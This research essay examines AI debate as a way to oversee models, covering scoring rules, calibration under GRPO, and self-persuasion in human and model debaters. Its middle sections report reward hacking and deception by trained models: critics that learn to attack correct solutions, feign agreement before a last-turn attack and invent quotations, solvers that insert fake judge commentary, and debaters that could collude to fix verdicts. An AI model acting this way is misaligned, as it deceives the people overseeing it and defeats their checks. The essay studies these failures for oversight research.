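The log score is harder to make safe because its penalty has no upper limit. Whatever its weight, giving up earns more reward than trying when the chance of success is low enough. Tan and colleagues avoided the problem in practice by making the weight so small that giving up was the better option only when the chance was below 1 in 203.

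These limits restrict one remedy for a debater that exaggerates to impress the judge. Raising L penalizes exaggeration more heavily, but if L is too high, a debater that chooses its own answer may start giving wrong ones. Hiding the report from the judge avoids this trade-off.

### Coordinating with the opponent

If two debaters divide a fixed prize, anything one gains comes from the other, so no agreement can make both better off. But an agreement could benefit both if the designer also rewards accurate forecasts from a separate budget.

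Suppose two evenly matched debaters compete for a prize of 1, and each also earns the Brier reward for forecasting the verdict. If they compete honestly, each forecasts 0.5 and earns 0.75 for the forecast. If they agree in advance which of them will lose, both can forecast the verdict with certainty and earn 1. If they choose the loser at random, perhaps from some detail of the question, each gains an average of 0.25 per debate over competing honestly. Their forecasts would be perfect because they had fixed the verdicts, which would no longer be evidence of which debater was right.

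The agreement might not last. The debater that is supposed to lose earns 1 by going along with it. If it forecasts 0.5 and tries to win, it expects 0.5 from the prize and 0.75 from the forecast, or 1.25 in total. It gains by breaking the agreement as long as the weight on the forecasts is less than twice the prize. Over many debates, though, the debaters could learn to take turns winning.

Rewarding each debater with its own forecast score minus its opponent's removes the joint gain, since the scores of two perfect forecasts cancel out. But this works only for rewards that the designer controls. In a summary of their work, Kenton and colleagues warn that already somewhat misaligned AIs could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training with models that don't yet collude, and using rewards that discourage them from learning to.

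### Critics that learned to attack everything

A debater can exploit its reward without a partner or a side bet. In July 2026, Wells and colleagues reported an experiment in which copies of Qwen3-30B debated competition mathematics problems. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic responded, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the solution. The critic earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. Each training step used 512 debates.

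The proposer's solutions became more accurate during training. With the small judge, their final accuracy was between that of a model trained without a critic and that of a model trained on the true answers. But the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they were correct. In four-turn debates, it first agreed that a solution looked right and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected correct solutions.

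The same pattern appeared more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters. The researchers blamed the rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, had no reason to be honest, and spoke last. The results came from a single random seed, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

When a critic calls the same solution correct and then incorrect, at least one of those statements isn't a report of what it believes. The reward explains both statements, since agreeing early may make the final attack more effective.

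### A fine for spurious critiques

Wells and colleagues suggested penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This would make each critique a bet, with the penalty as the stake.

Suppose a critique raises the critic's chance of winning a prize of 1 by 40 percentage points. Some settlement procedure catches half of the spurious critiques but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. With a penalty of 2, a critic that gives its critique probability p of being sound expects to lose

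2 × [0.5(1 − p) + 0.1p] = 1 − 0.8p.

The critic should attack only if the expected penalty is less than 0.4, so p must be above 0.75. Its decision to attack would then be evidence of what it believes. If the procedure instead flagged 20% of all critiques, sound or not, a penalty above 2 would deter every critique and a smaller one would deter none.

The judge that was misled by the attacks can't be trusted to settle this bet, and neither can the proposer, which would gain by calling every critique spurious. An answer key could settle some cases in mathematics, but it shows only whether the final answer is right. A critic could escape the penalty after inventing a flaw in a wrong solution, or be penalized for pointing out a real gap in a solution with the right answer.

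Someone would therefore have to check the critic's objection, so it must be more specific than a complaint that the solution is "incomplete". The designer could save effort by checking a random share of critiques and raising the penalty to match. But a critic that knows a solution is wrong and can't find the mistake, as in an obfuscated argument, would have to stay silent.

It also matters whether the critic's penalty goes to the proposer. If it does, the debaters' total reward stays fixed, but the proposer gains a reason to write correct solutions that look wrong. If nobody receives the penalty, the debaters' total reward may be higher when the critic says less, which gives them a reason to coordinate.

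### Google DeepMind's more positive result

In Google DeepMind's experiment, by contrast, debate training reduced reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver began to include commentary in its solutions written as if it came from the judge or the critic. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60%.

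With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two models. The gain in peak accuracy was only about 2 points, but staying near the peak matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

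The critic still tried to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate, and caused the solver's accuracy to collapse. The main results required a word limit on critiques, and the researchers tested limits of up to 150 words. Even with a limit, the critic conceded often at the start of training but rarely by the end, and it quibbled over the wording of problems. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions did not change what it eventually learned. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Giving the solver a round of rebuttal helped the weakened judge.

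The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, solutions improved while critics learned to mislead the judge. They differ mainly in how badly the critics misled it. DeepMind's critics had strict word limits and faced a more capable judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues' model had also largely mastered its easier problems at the start, so the researchers limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

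A judge can also become less accurate and still train the proposer to be right. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, which makes it right 76% of the time. Now suppose the critic's attacks reduce these acceptance rates to 30% and 5%. The judge is then right only 43% of the time, but it is still much more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, so the proposer gains by solving the problem.

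How often responses exploit a flaw at the start of training may matter too. In simulations of training against a flawed checker, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that correctness rose when 10% of responses initially exploited the flaw, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%. Anything that makes exploitation rarer at the start, such as a word limit, could therefore affect whether correctness rises or falls, as well as how fast it changes.

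Neither result makes the critic's arguments a good guide to its beliefs. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney and accept that it may lie as long as the solver's answers improve.

They also tested the critic's ability to assess solutions separately from its ability to persuade the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it using the answer key, but it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A supervisor who wants the critic's opinion would therefore do better to ask for it separately and score it against the truth, at least where an answer key exists.

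### Paying for the phrase "I agree"

Adding a reward for accurate confidence can lead to shortcuts elsewhere. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes training models to revise their answers after reading other agents' answers. Each model also stated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward combined correctness with a log score for that confidence.

During training, the models stopped discussing the other agents' reasoning and gave only a final answer. They received no reward for discussion. The researchers then added a bonus for phrases such as "I agree", "but I think" and "convinced". In the final reward, this bonus had a weight of 5, compared with 10 for correctness and 3 for confidence.

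The patch rewards signs of engagement, which a model can produce without considering anyone else's argument. It also makes the phrases less useful as evidence. When a model writes that another agent has convinced it, the reader can't tell whether the argument affected its answer or the model wrote the phrase for the bonus. Finding out would require a separate test, such as changing the other agent's argument and checking whether the model's answer changes.

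### How a training algorithm can undo a proper scoring rule

Even with an honest settlement and no competing rewards, the training algorithm can change which report does best. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, samples a group of responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive values more likely and responses with negative values less likely.

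Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and a group contains two reports, 0.7 and 0.8. Under the Brier reward, they earn these amounts:

| | Claim true (70%) | Claim false (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Report of 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Value for 0.8 after subtracting the group average | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Value for 0.8 after also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

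Subtracting the average score preserves the honest report's advantage, but dividing by the standard deviation removes information about the margin by which each report won or lost. In a group of two, this division turns a proper scoring rule into a contest with a fixed prize for the higher score. The exaggerated report wins that contest 70% of the time, so training reinforces it.

Larger groups have a similar problem. If the reports cluster closely around r, the Brier reward changes at a rate of 2(1 − r) when the claim is true and −2r when it is false. The standard deviations are proportional to the sizes of these same rates, so dividing by them leaves a push of +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, apart from a common factor. The average push is

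p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is positive whenever p is above one half, whatever r is, so the best report is then 1. The same cancellation occurs with the log score.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) confirmed this effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* by training a simple simulated model with the log score to predict random outcomes with known probabilities. Under standard GRPO, the model learned to report 0.01, the lowest value available, when the true probability was below one half, and 0.99, the highest, when it was above. The average gap between predictions and actual frequencies was 0.24, but it fell below 0.01 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

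They found the same problem when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The gap was 0.29 when the algorithm divided by the standard deviation and about 0.04 when it didn't. If predictions above 50% counted as a yes, the model was about equally accurate in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two other common algorithms, which don't divide by the standard deviation, also gave well-calibrated predictions.

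In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. They proved that the division can exaggerate probabilities, flatten them or shift them between answers, depending on how much the rewards vary under each outcome. When they trained a model to forecast real events, the division made its probabilities too extreme and worsened its Brier and log scores, but barely changed how often its top choice was right. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also leaves out the division when training with a Brier reward.

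So a debater could report a probability of 0.99 while believing 0.7, even if the designer used a proper scoring rule and settled every claim correctly. To infer the belief from the report, an observer needs to know the update rule as well as the scoring rule.

Subtracting the average can also cause trouble when a reward depends on the other responses in the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that GRPO then trains the model to make each response beat the others. If a designer samples two reports and rewards both for agreeing, they always receive the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the model learns nothing from it. With four reports, GRPO gives the agreement bonus only a third of its intended weight. The designer could avoid this by comparing each report with one from outside the group.

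In this kind of training, the model also learns only from the confidence values it produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a debater always says 90% or 95%, it never receives the higher average reward that a report of 60% might earn. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes a related failure on easy questions, where many responses were correct and stated the maximum confidence. These responses all received the same reward, so the model learned little until the researchers switched to questions it got right about half the time. Guan and Hou's estimator didn't become reliably calibrated under a Brier score either, which shows that direct feedback on each report isn't always enough.

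## Whether arguing a side changes the belief being measured

A debater can report its probability honestly and still mislead an overseer if preparing one side of the argument has changed what it thinks. Frank Ramsey noticed a version of this problem in 1926. He wrote that offering someone a bet to measure their belief may change their opinion, much as putting an electric charge into a field to measure it can disturb the field.

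The offer of a bet can carry information. If an overseer offers a debater a bet on whether a program has a bug, the debater may suspect that somebody has found one. A bet can also affect the event itself. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* discusses cases in which a person's belief in a claim differs from their belief that it would be true if they bet on it. Suppose a programmer gives herself a 50% chance of finishing a job by Friday, but would have an 80% chance if she had money riding on it. She should pay up to 0.80 for a bet that pays 1 if she finishes, even though her degree of belief before the offer was 0.5.

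In 2007, the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued against defining belief by betting. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has opinions about the mountains in front of him but no preferences, so he has no reason to take either side of a bet. They also rejected definitions based on preferences more generally, and concluded that degree of belief should be a basic concept. On their view, a bet can still be evidence of a belief.

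Suppose a model's odds imply that a claim has a probability of 0.7 when the model argues for it and 0.5 when it argues against it. If a belief is just a betting rate, the model has a different belief in each role, and it makes no sense to ask which one is real. If bets are only evidence of belief, the model may have had one belief in both roles, or it may never have had a settled one. An overseer wants a probability that doesn't depend on which side the model was assigned.

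The overseer can look for a change in belief by checking whether the model's odds on related claims fit together, by giving two copies opposite sides and comparing their reports, or by asking a model the same question before and after it argues.

### Odds that fit together

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested whether 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave coherent probabilities. The models saw a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and estimated the chances of 14 events, such as a small fall the next day. Each question went to a separate session, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked that someone could make by betting against those probabilities. This profit is zero if the probabilities are coherent.

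In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to "one or the other", but the first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bought both separate bets and sold the combined one would gain about 0.033 whatever happened, or 0.011 per unit staked. An overseer can find this inconsistency without knowing what the stock did, so the same check could be run on claims that nobody can settle.

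The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, so random variation explains little of the incoherence in its odds.

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Mentioning a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and expressing optimism had the largest effects, but even a mention of having had coffee that morning had some effect. Andrews and Sarkar didn't ask the models to argue a side, but an instruction to argue that a stock will rise is a much stronger hint than a mention of coffee, so it would be surprising if it had no effect.

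When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. It may have reasoned better about the stock, or just made its answers consistent with each other. An overseer looking for a stable belief should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions.

Passing this test doesn't show that a model believes its answers, or that they are accurate. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A debater could also be coherent within each role. It might give a claim a probability of 0.75 and its negation 0.25 when it argues for the claim, and reverse the numbers when it argues against it.

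The overseer can detect this by treating the two copies' answers as a single set of prices. It buys a bet on the claim for 0.25 from the copy arguing against it, sells the same bet for 0.75 to the copy arguing for it, and makes 0.50 whatever happens. That is a profit of 0.25 per unit staked, more than the average for any of the 15 models. This measure of incoherence is always half the gap between the two copies' prices.

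### People who persuade themselves

The best evidence that arguing a side changes beliefs comes from studies of people. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers drew sides at random for each of 19 motions, and debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing research. They answered questions at the start of the tournament, just before each debate, and just after it but before hearing the result.

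Some of the questions were about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, debaters gave the probability that more than 35% of people surveyed in the UK in 2018 saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters also gave the probability that the proposition, the side arguing for the motion, would win at least half of the other debates on it. This question left out their own debate so that their answers wouldn't depend on how good they thought they were at debating. The researchers paid for both kinds of answer using the binarised scoring rule.

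At the start of the tournament, the debaters who would argue for the motion and those who would argue against it gave the same answers about facts on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion rated facts that favoured it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than those arguing against it did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that the proposition would win elsewhere. Debaters knew that sides were drawn at random, so they could learn nothing about the motion's merits from the side they were given.

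After an hour of debate, the two groups were still 5.1 points apart on facts and 7.9 points apart on confidence, and neither gap had changed by a statistically significant amount. Debaters did pay attention to their opponents, though. At the online tournaments, the average number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. When they answered factual questions again on the second day, the gap on facts was still about 80% as large as right after the debates.

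Debaters with more years of practice had about half as large a gap in factual beliefs as less experienced debaters, but the same gap in confidence. Debaters also knew about the effect. Adjudicators at the online tournaments predicted gaps of 10.5 points for facts and 7.7 for confidence, and the actual gaps were 7.8 and 7.2.

One cause seems to be that people mostly think of arguments for their own side. While preparing, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. The debaters apparently didn't take into account that they had searched harder for arguments on one side.

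The gap in factual beliefs also varied a lot between motions. It was more than three times the average for a motion on using private military companies against terrorism, and close to zero or reversed for a few others. An overseer who measured the effect on one topic and subtracted it from reports on another could therefore make those reports less accurate.

Debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side. Their side had no clear effect on these choices before the debate and a small effect afterwards. The effects at competitions were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. That average may be too high, because researchers may have chosen topics likely to produce an effect, and journals may have been less willing to publish studies that found none.

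### Honest reports of a changed belief

The scoring rule may have worked as intended in this study. It rewards debaters for reporting what they believe at the time, regardless of how they came to believe it.

Suppose a debater would have given a claim a probability of 0.56 if it had no side, but gives it 0.60 after preparing to argue for it. Under its current belief, reporting 0.60 earns an average Brier reward of 0.7600 and reporting 0.56 earns 0.7584, so the debater would see going back to 0.56 as a mistake. Multiplying the reward by ten gives 7.600 and 7.584, and 0.60 is still the best report. A larger reward can help only if it makes the debater think harder about whether 0.60 is right.

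Deliberate exaggeration, by contrast, should shrink to a tenth when the reward for accuracy is ten times as large. Schwardmann and colleagues in effect tested this at the online tournaments by randomly setting the prize for accuracy at either €5 or €50.

The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 points with the large one. If debaters had been exaggerating for some fixed benefit, the gap should have fallen to about 0.8 points. The estimates are imprecise, but the 95% interval for the change, from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 7, excludes the predicted fall of nearly 7 points. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points, but that fall was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

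The debaters had little to gain from thinking harder. If preparing a side moves a debater's belief by about 4 points, the chance of winning the prize falls by only 0.04², or 0.16 percentage points, which is worth about 8 cents with a €50 prize. Schwardmann and colleagues put the loss at €2 by comparing debaters, who would have won the prize 65.3% of the time, with adjudicators, who had no side and would have won 69.3% of the time. But a uniform shift of 4 points can't explain most of that difference. The adjudicators may also have known more, or some debaters may have moved much further than average.

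The drift towards 50% that Danz and colleagues found under the binarised rule probably doesn't explain the gap either, because it would pull the two sides' reports closer together. The true gap in beliefs may therefore have been larger than the reported one.

Unlike a person filling in a survey, a debater trained on a scoring rule is reinforced according to the scores its reports actually receive, not the scores it expects. When sides are assigned at random, they contain no information about the truth, so a debater that lets its side influence its report scores lower on average. With enough correctly settled claims, training should remove this influence.

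A shift of 0.04, though, worsens the score by only 0.0016 per claim, so training could easily fail to correct it. A reward for winning might also encourage the shift, if a debater argues better when it is convinced. At the competitions, debaters whose original beliefs happened to fit their side got slightly higher marks, but the evidence for this was weak.

### Language models that both expect to win

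In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate six policy motions. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their own victory. The study included 60 debates in each of four conditions.

| Opponent and information | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates where both sides closed at 75% or more |
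|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy, with both sides' bets visible to both debaters | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

The instructions encouraged the models to think of these bets as dollar amounts, but nobody paid out on them, and no model received a reward for accuracy. The bets are therefore closer to survey answers than to stakes, and they don't show what the models would have reported if they had been trained with a scoring rule.

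Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have such a high chance of winning. Both debaters cannot be right, but they can disagree without either contradicting itself. Overconfidence is clearer in the average bet, which should be 50% if debaters are well calibrated, because every debate has one winner. If every debater bet 83%, the average Brier penalty would be 0.36, compared with 0.25 if every debater bet 50%.

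One debater might have good reason to become more confident during a debate, perhaps because its opponent's rebuttal was weak. But its opponent should then become less confident, so the average confidence of the two should stay the same. It rose in all four conditions. Even when the models knew that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

Models differed around that opening average, with Gemini 2.0 Flash starting at 36% and GPT-4o mini at 57%. Their initial overconfidence also varied when they debated copies of themselves, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened at 56% and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 at 77%.

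The bets were about winning, not about whether the motion was right. Prasad and Nguyen also couldn't say who had won, because their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The judges also chose the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. A debater who knew this could sensibly have bet 70% when opposing a motion, but should then have bet 30% when supporting one.

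Two copies that each give themselves a 75.2% chance of winning are about 50 points apart on the chance that the proposition wins. The human debaters were only 6 to 8 points apart, but the question they answered excluded their own debates. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which US college debaters put their own chances at 65% on average. The models' initial estimates against their own copies were very close to this, so the models may not have been unusually overconfident at first.

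The experiment would have shown more about the effect of taking a side if another copy of the model had read each debate without arguing for either side. Some of the confidence may come from a habit of giving numbers around 70%, which is roughly what people mean by "likely", but a fixed habit doesn't explain why the bets rose during the debates.

Prompting models to consider why their opponent could win limited the rise in their average bet to 3 points over a debate, from 67% to 70%. This fits the finding that human debaters think of too few arguments for the other side. Letting the debaters see each other's bets made almost no difference to the average bet, but neither side gained anything by bluffing.

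The ten models date from early 2025 or earlier and are now far behind the best available. No one seems to have directly replicated the finding with models from 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Models after an argument

Other experiments have asked models about the question being debated, not just their chances of winning. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. Pairs of models from different developers then took sides, tried to convince each other for ten rounds, and answered the same questions again.

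GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 24.9%. GPT-5's position moved an average of 29 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People at the debating competitions moved towards the side they argued. The models may instead have moved towards their opponents' positions, since the pairs often disagreed from the start.

Some of this movement could be noise. An answer that starts near 0 or 100 has little room to move except towards the other end, so random variation also looks like a change of mind. However, GPT-5 changed its position on political questions only 1.7% of the time after researching them on the web. Those questions were different, but the result suggests that its answers vary less without a debate.

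Geng and colleagues also looked at actions, such as a model's choice of tool when that choice implied a position. Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed 40.0% of the time after a debate, much more often than its statements. GPT-5's statements changed more often (54.7%) than its actions (40.6%). A bet is an action, so a model's bets might shift after a debate even if its stated opinion stays the same.

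Writing an argument may change a model's answers even without an opponent. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote essays for or against Vladimir Putin, or about an unrelated statistical topic, and then rated him as a leader. Its ratings moved towards the side it had argued, and moved further when the instructions presented the choice of essay as its own. This looks like human self-persuasion, but language models also tend to stay consistent with text already in the conversation.

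The difference may matter less to an overseer than it seems, because the effect of arguing a side ends with the conversation. A person can't forget having prepared a case, but a new session with the same model starts without any of the arguments, unless the developer has since trained the model on them.

A model's reported confidence can stay fairly stable during a debate and still be a poor guide to whether the model is right. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a study of models that discuss a question together, found that confidence after a second round of debate had a correlation of 0.69 with confidence after the first, but only 0.10 with whether the model was right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence.

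Agreement between copies can be just as uninformative. For two of the three models tested in *The Cost of Consensus*, every member stated exactly the same confidence in more than half of the teams. Debate also made confidence less informative. On one set of questions, a Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it reconsidered them alone, but only 1.4 points more after a debate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that models became more confident after changing their answer, even when the new answer was wrong.

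The models had no side to defend in these discussions, but the results still show that an overseer needs to know whether a debater's report responds to evidence, as well as whether it stays the same when the debater changes roles. If a debater says 90% in both roles, the overseer could remove the main evidence for the claim and ask again. If the answer is still 90%, the number probably reflects a habit more than a belief about the claim.

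### Asking before the debate, or asking both sides

Collecting reports before assigning sides avoids the role's influence. At the competitions, the gap appeared within 15 minutes of the draw, so a survey taken just before the first speech was too late.

It also matters that debaters don't know which side they will argue. Schwardmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by two of the same researchers, in which people who knew they would later have to convince others that they had done well on an intelligence test rated their own performance about 6 points higher than people who didn't know. A debater that expects to argue but hasn't yet been assigned a side has no particular side to lean toward.

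An early report may not be stable, though. Carro and colleagues discarded about half of their questions because rewording them changed some models' answers.

An early report also can't reflect anything learned during the debate. This is unavoidable with people, but an overseer can give the finished transcript to a new copy of the model, which can learn from both debaters without having taken a side or prepared a case. However, a misleading argument could fool that copy, just as it could fool a judge. Reading alone can also change a model's answers. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts on political subjects.

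The other approach is to ask both sides and average their reports, and the human data suggest that this can work well. At the online tournaments, one side gave an average probability of 51.5% to facts that favoured the proposition, and the other side gave 60.5%. The midpoint is 56.0%, close to the 54.6% average among adjudicators, who had no side. But averaging doesn't remove errors that both sides share. Across all four tournaments, the correct answer favoured the proposition only about 47% of the time.

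A simple average can also be wrong when a claim is nearly certain, because one copy's report can shift less than the other's. Suppose a model without a side would give a claim a probability of 0.9, and that arguing for the claim adds 1 to the log odds while arguing against it subtracts 1. The two copies then report 0.96 and 0.77, which average 0.86. Averaging the log odds would recover 0.9. If taking a side instead moved every report by the same number of percentage points, the simple average would be right. An overseer could find out which average is closer by comparing both with the reports of copies that have no side.

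The gap between the two copies' reports is often as useful as their average. Reports of 0.58 and 0.52 suggest that the model gives the claim a probability of about 0.55 whichever side it argues, as long as its reports also respond to evidence. Reports of 0.95 and 0.15 have the same average, but neither copy behaved as though the probability was 0.55, so the overseer has little reason to call 0.55 the model's belief.
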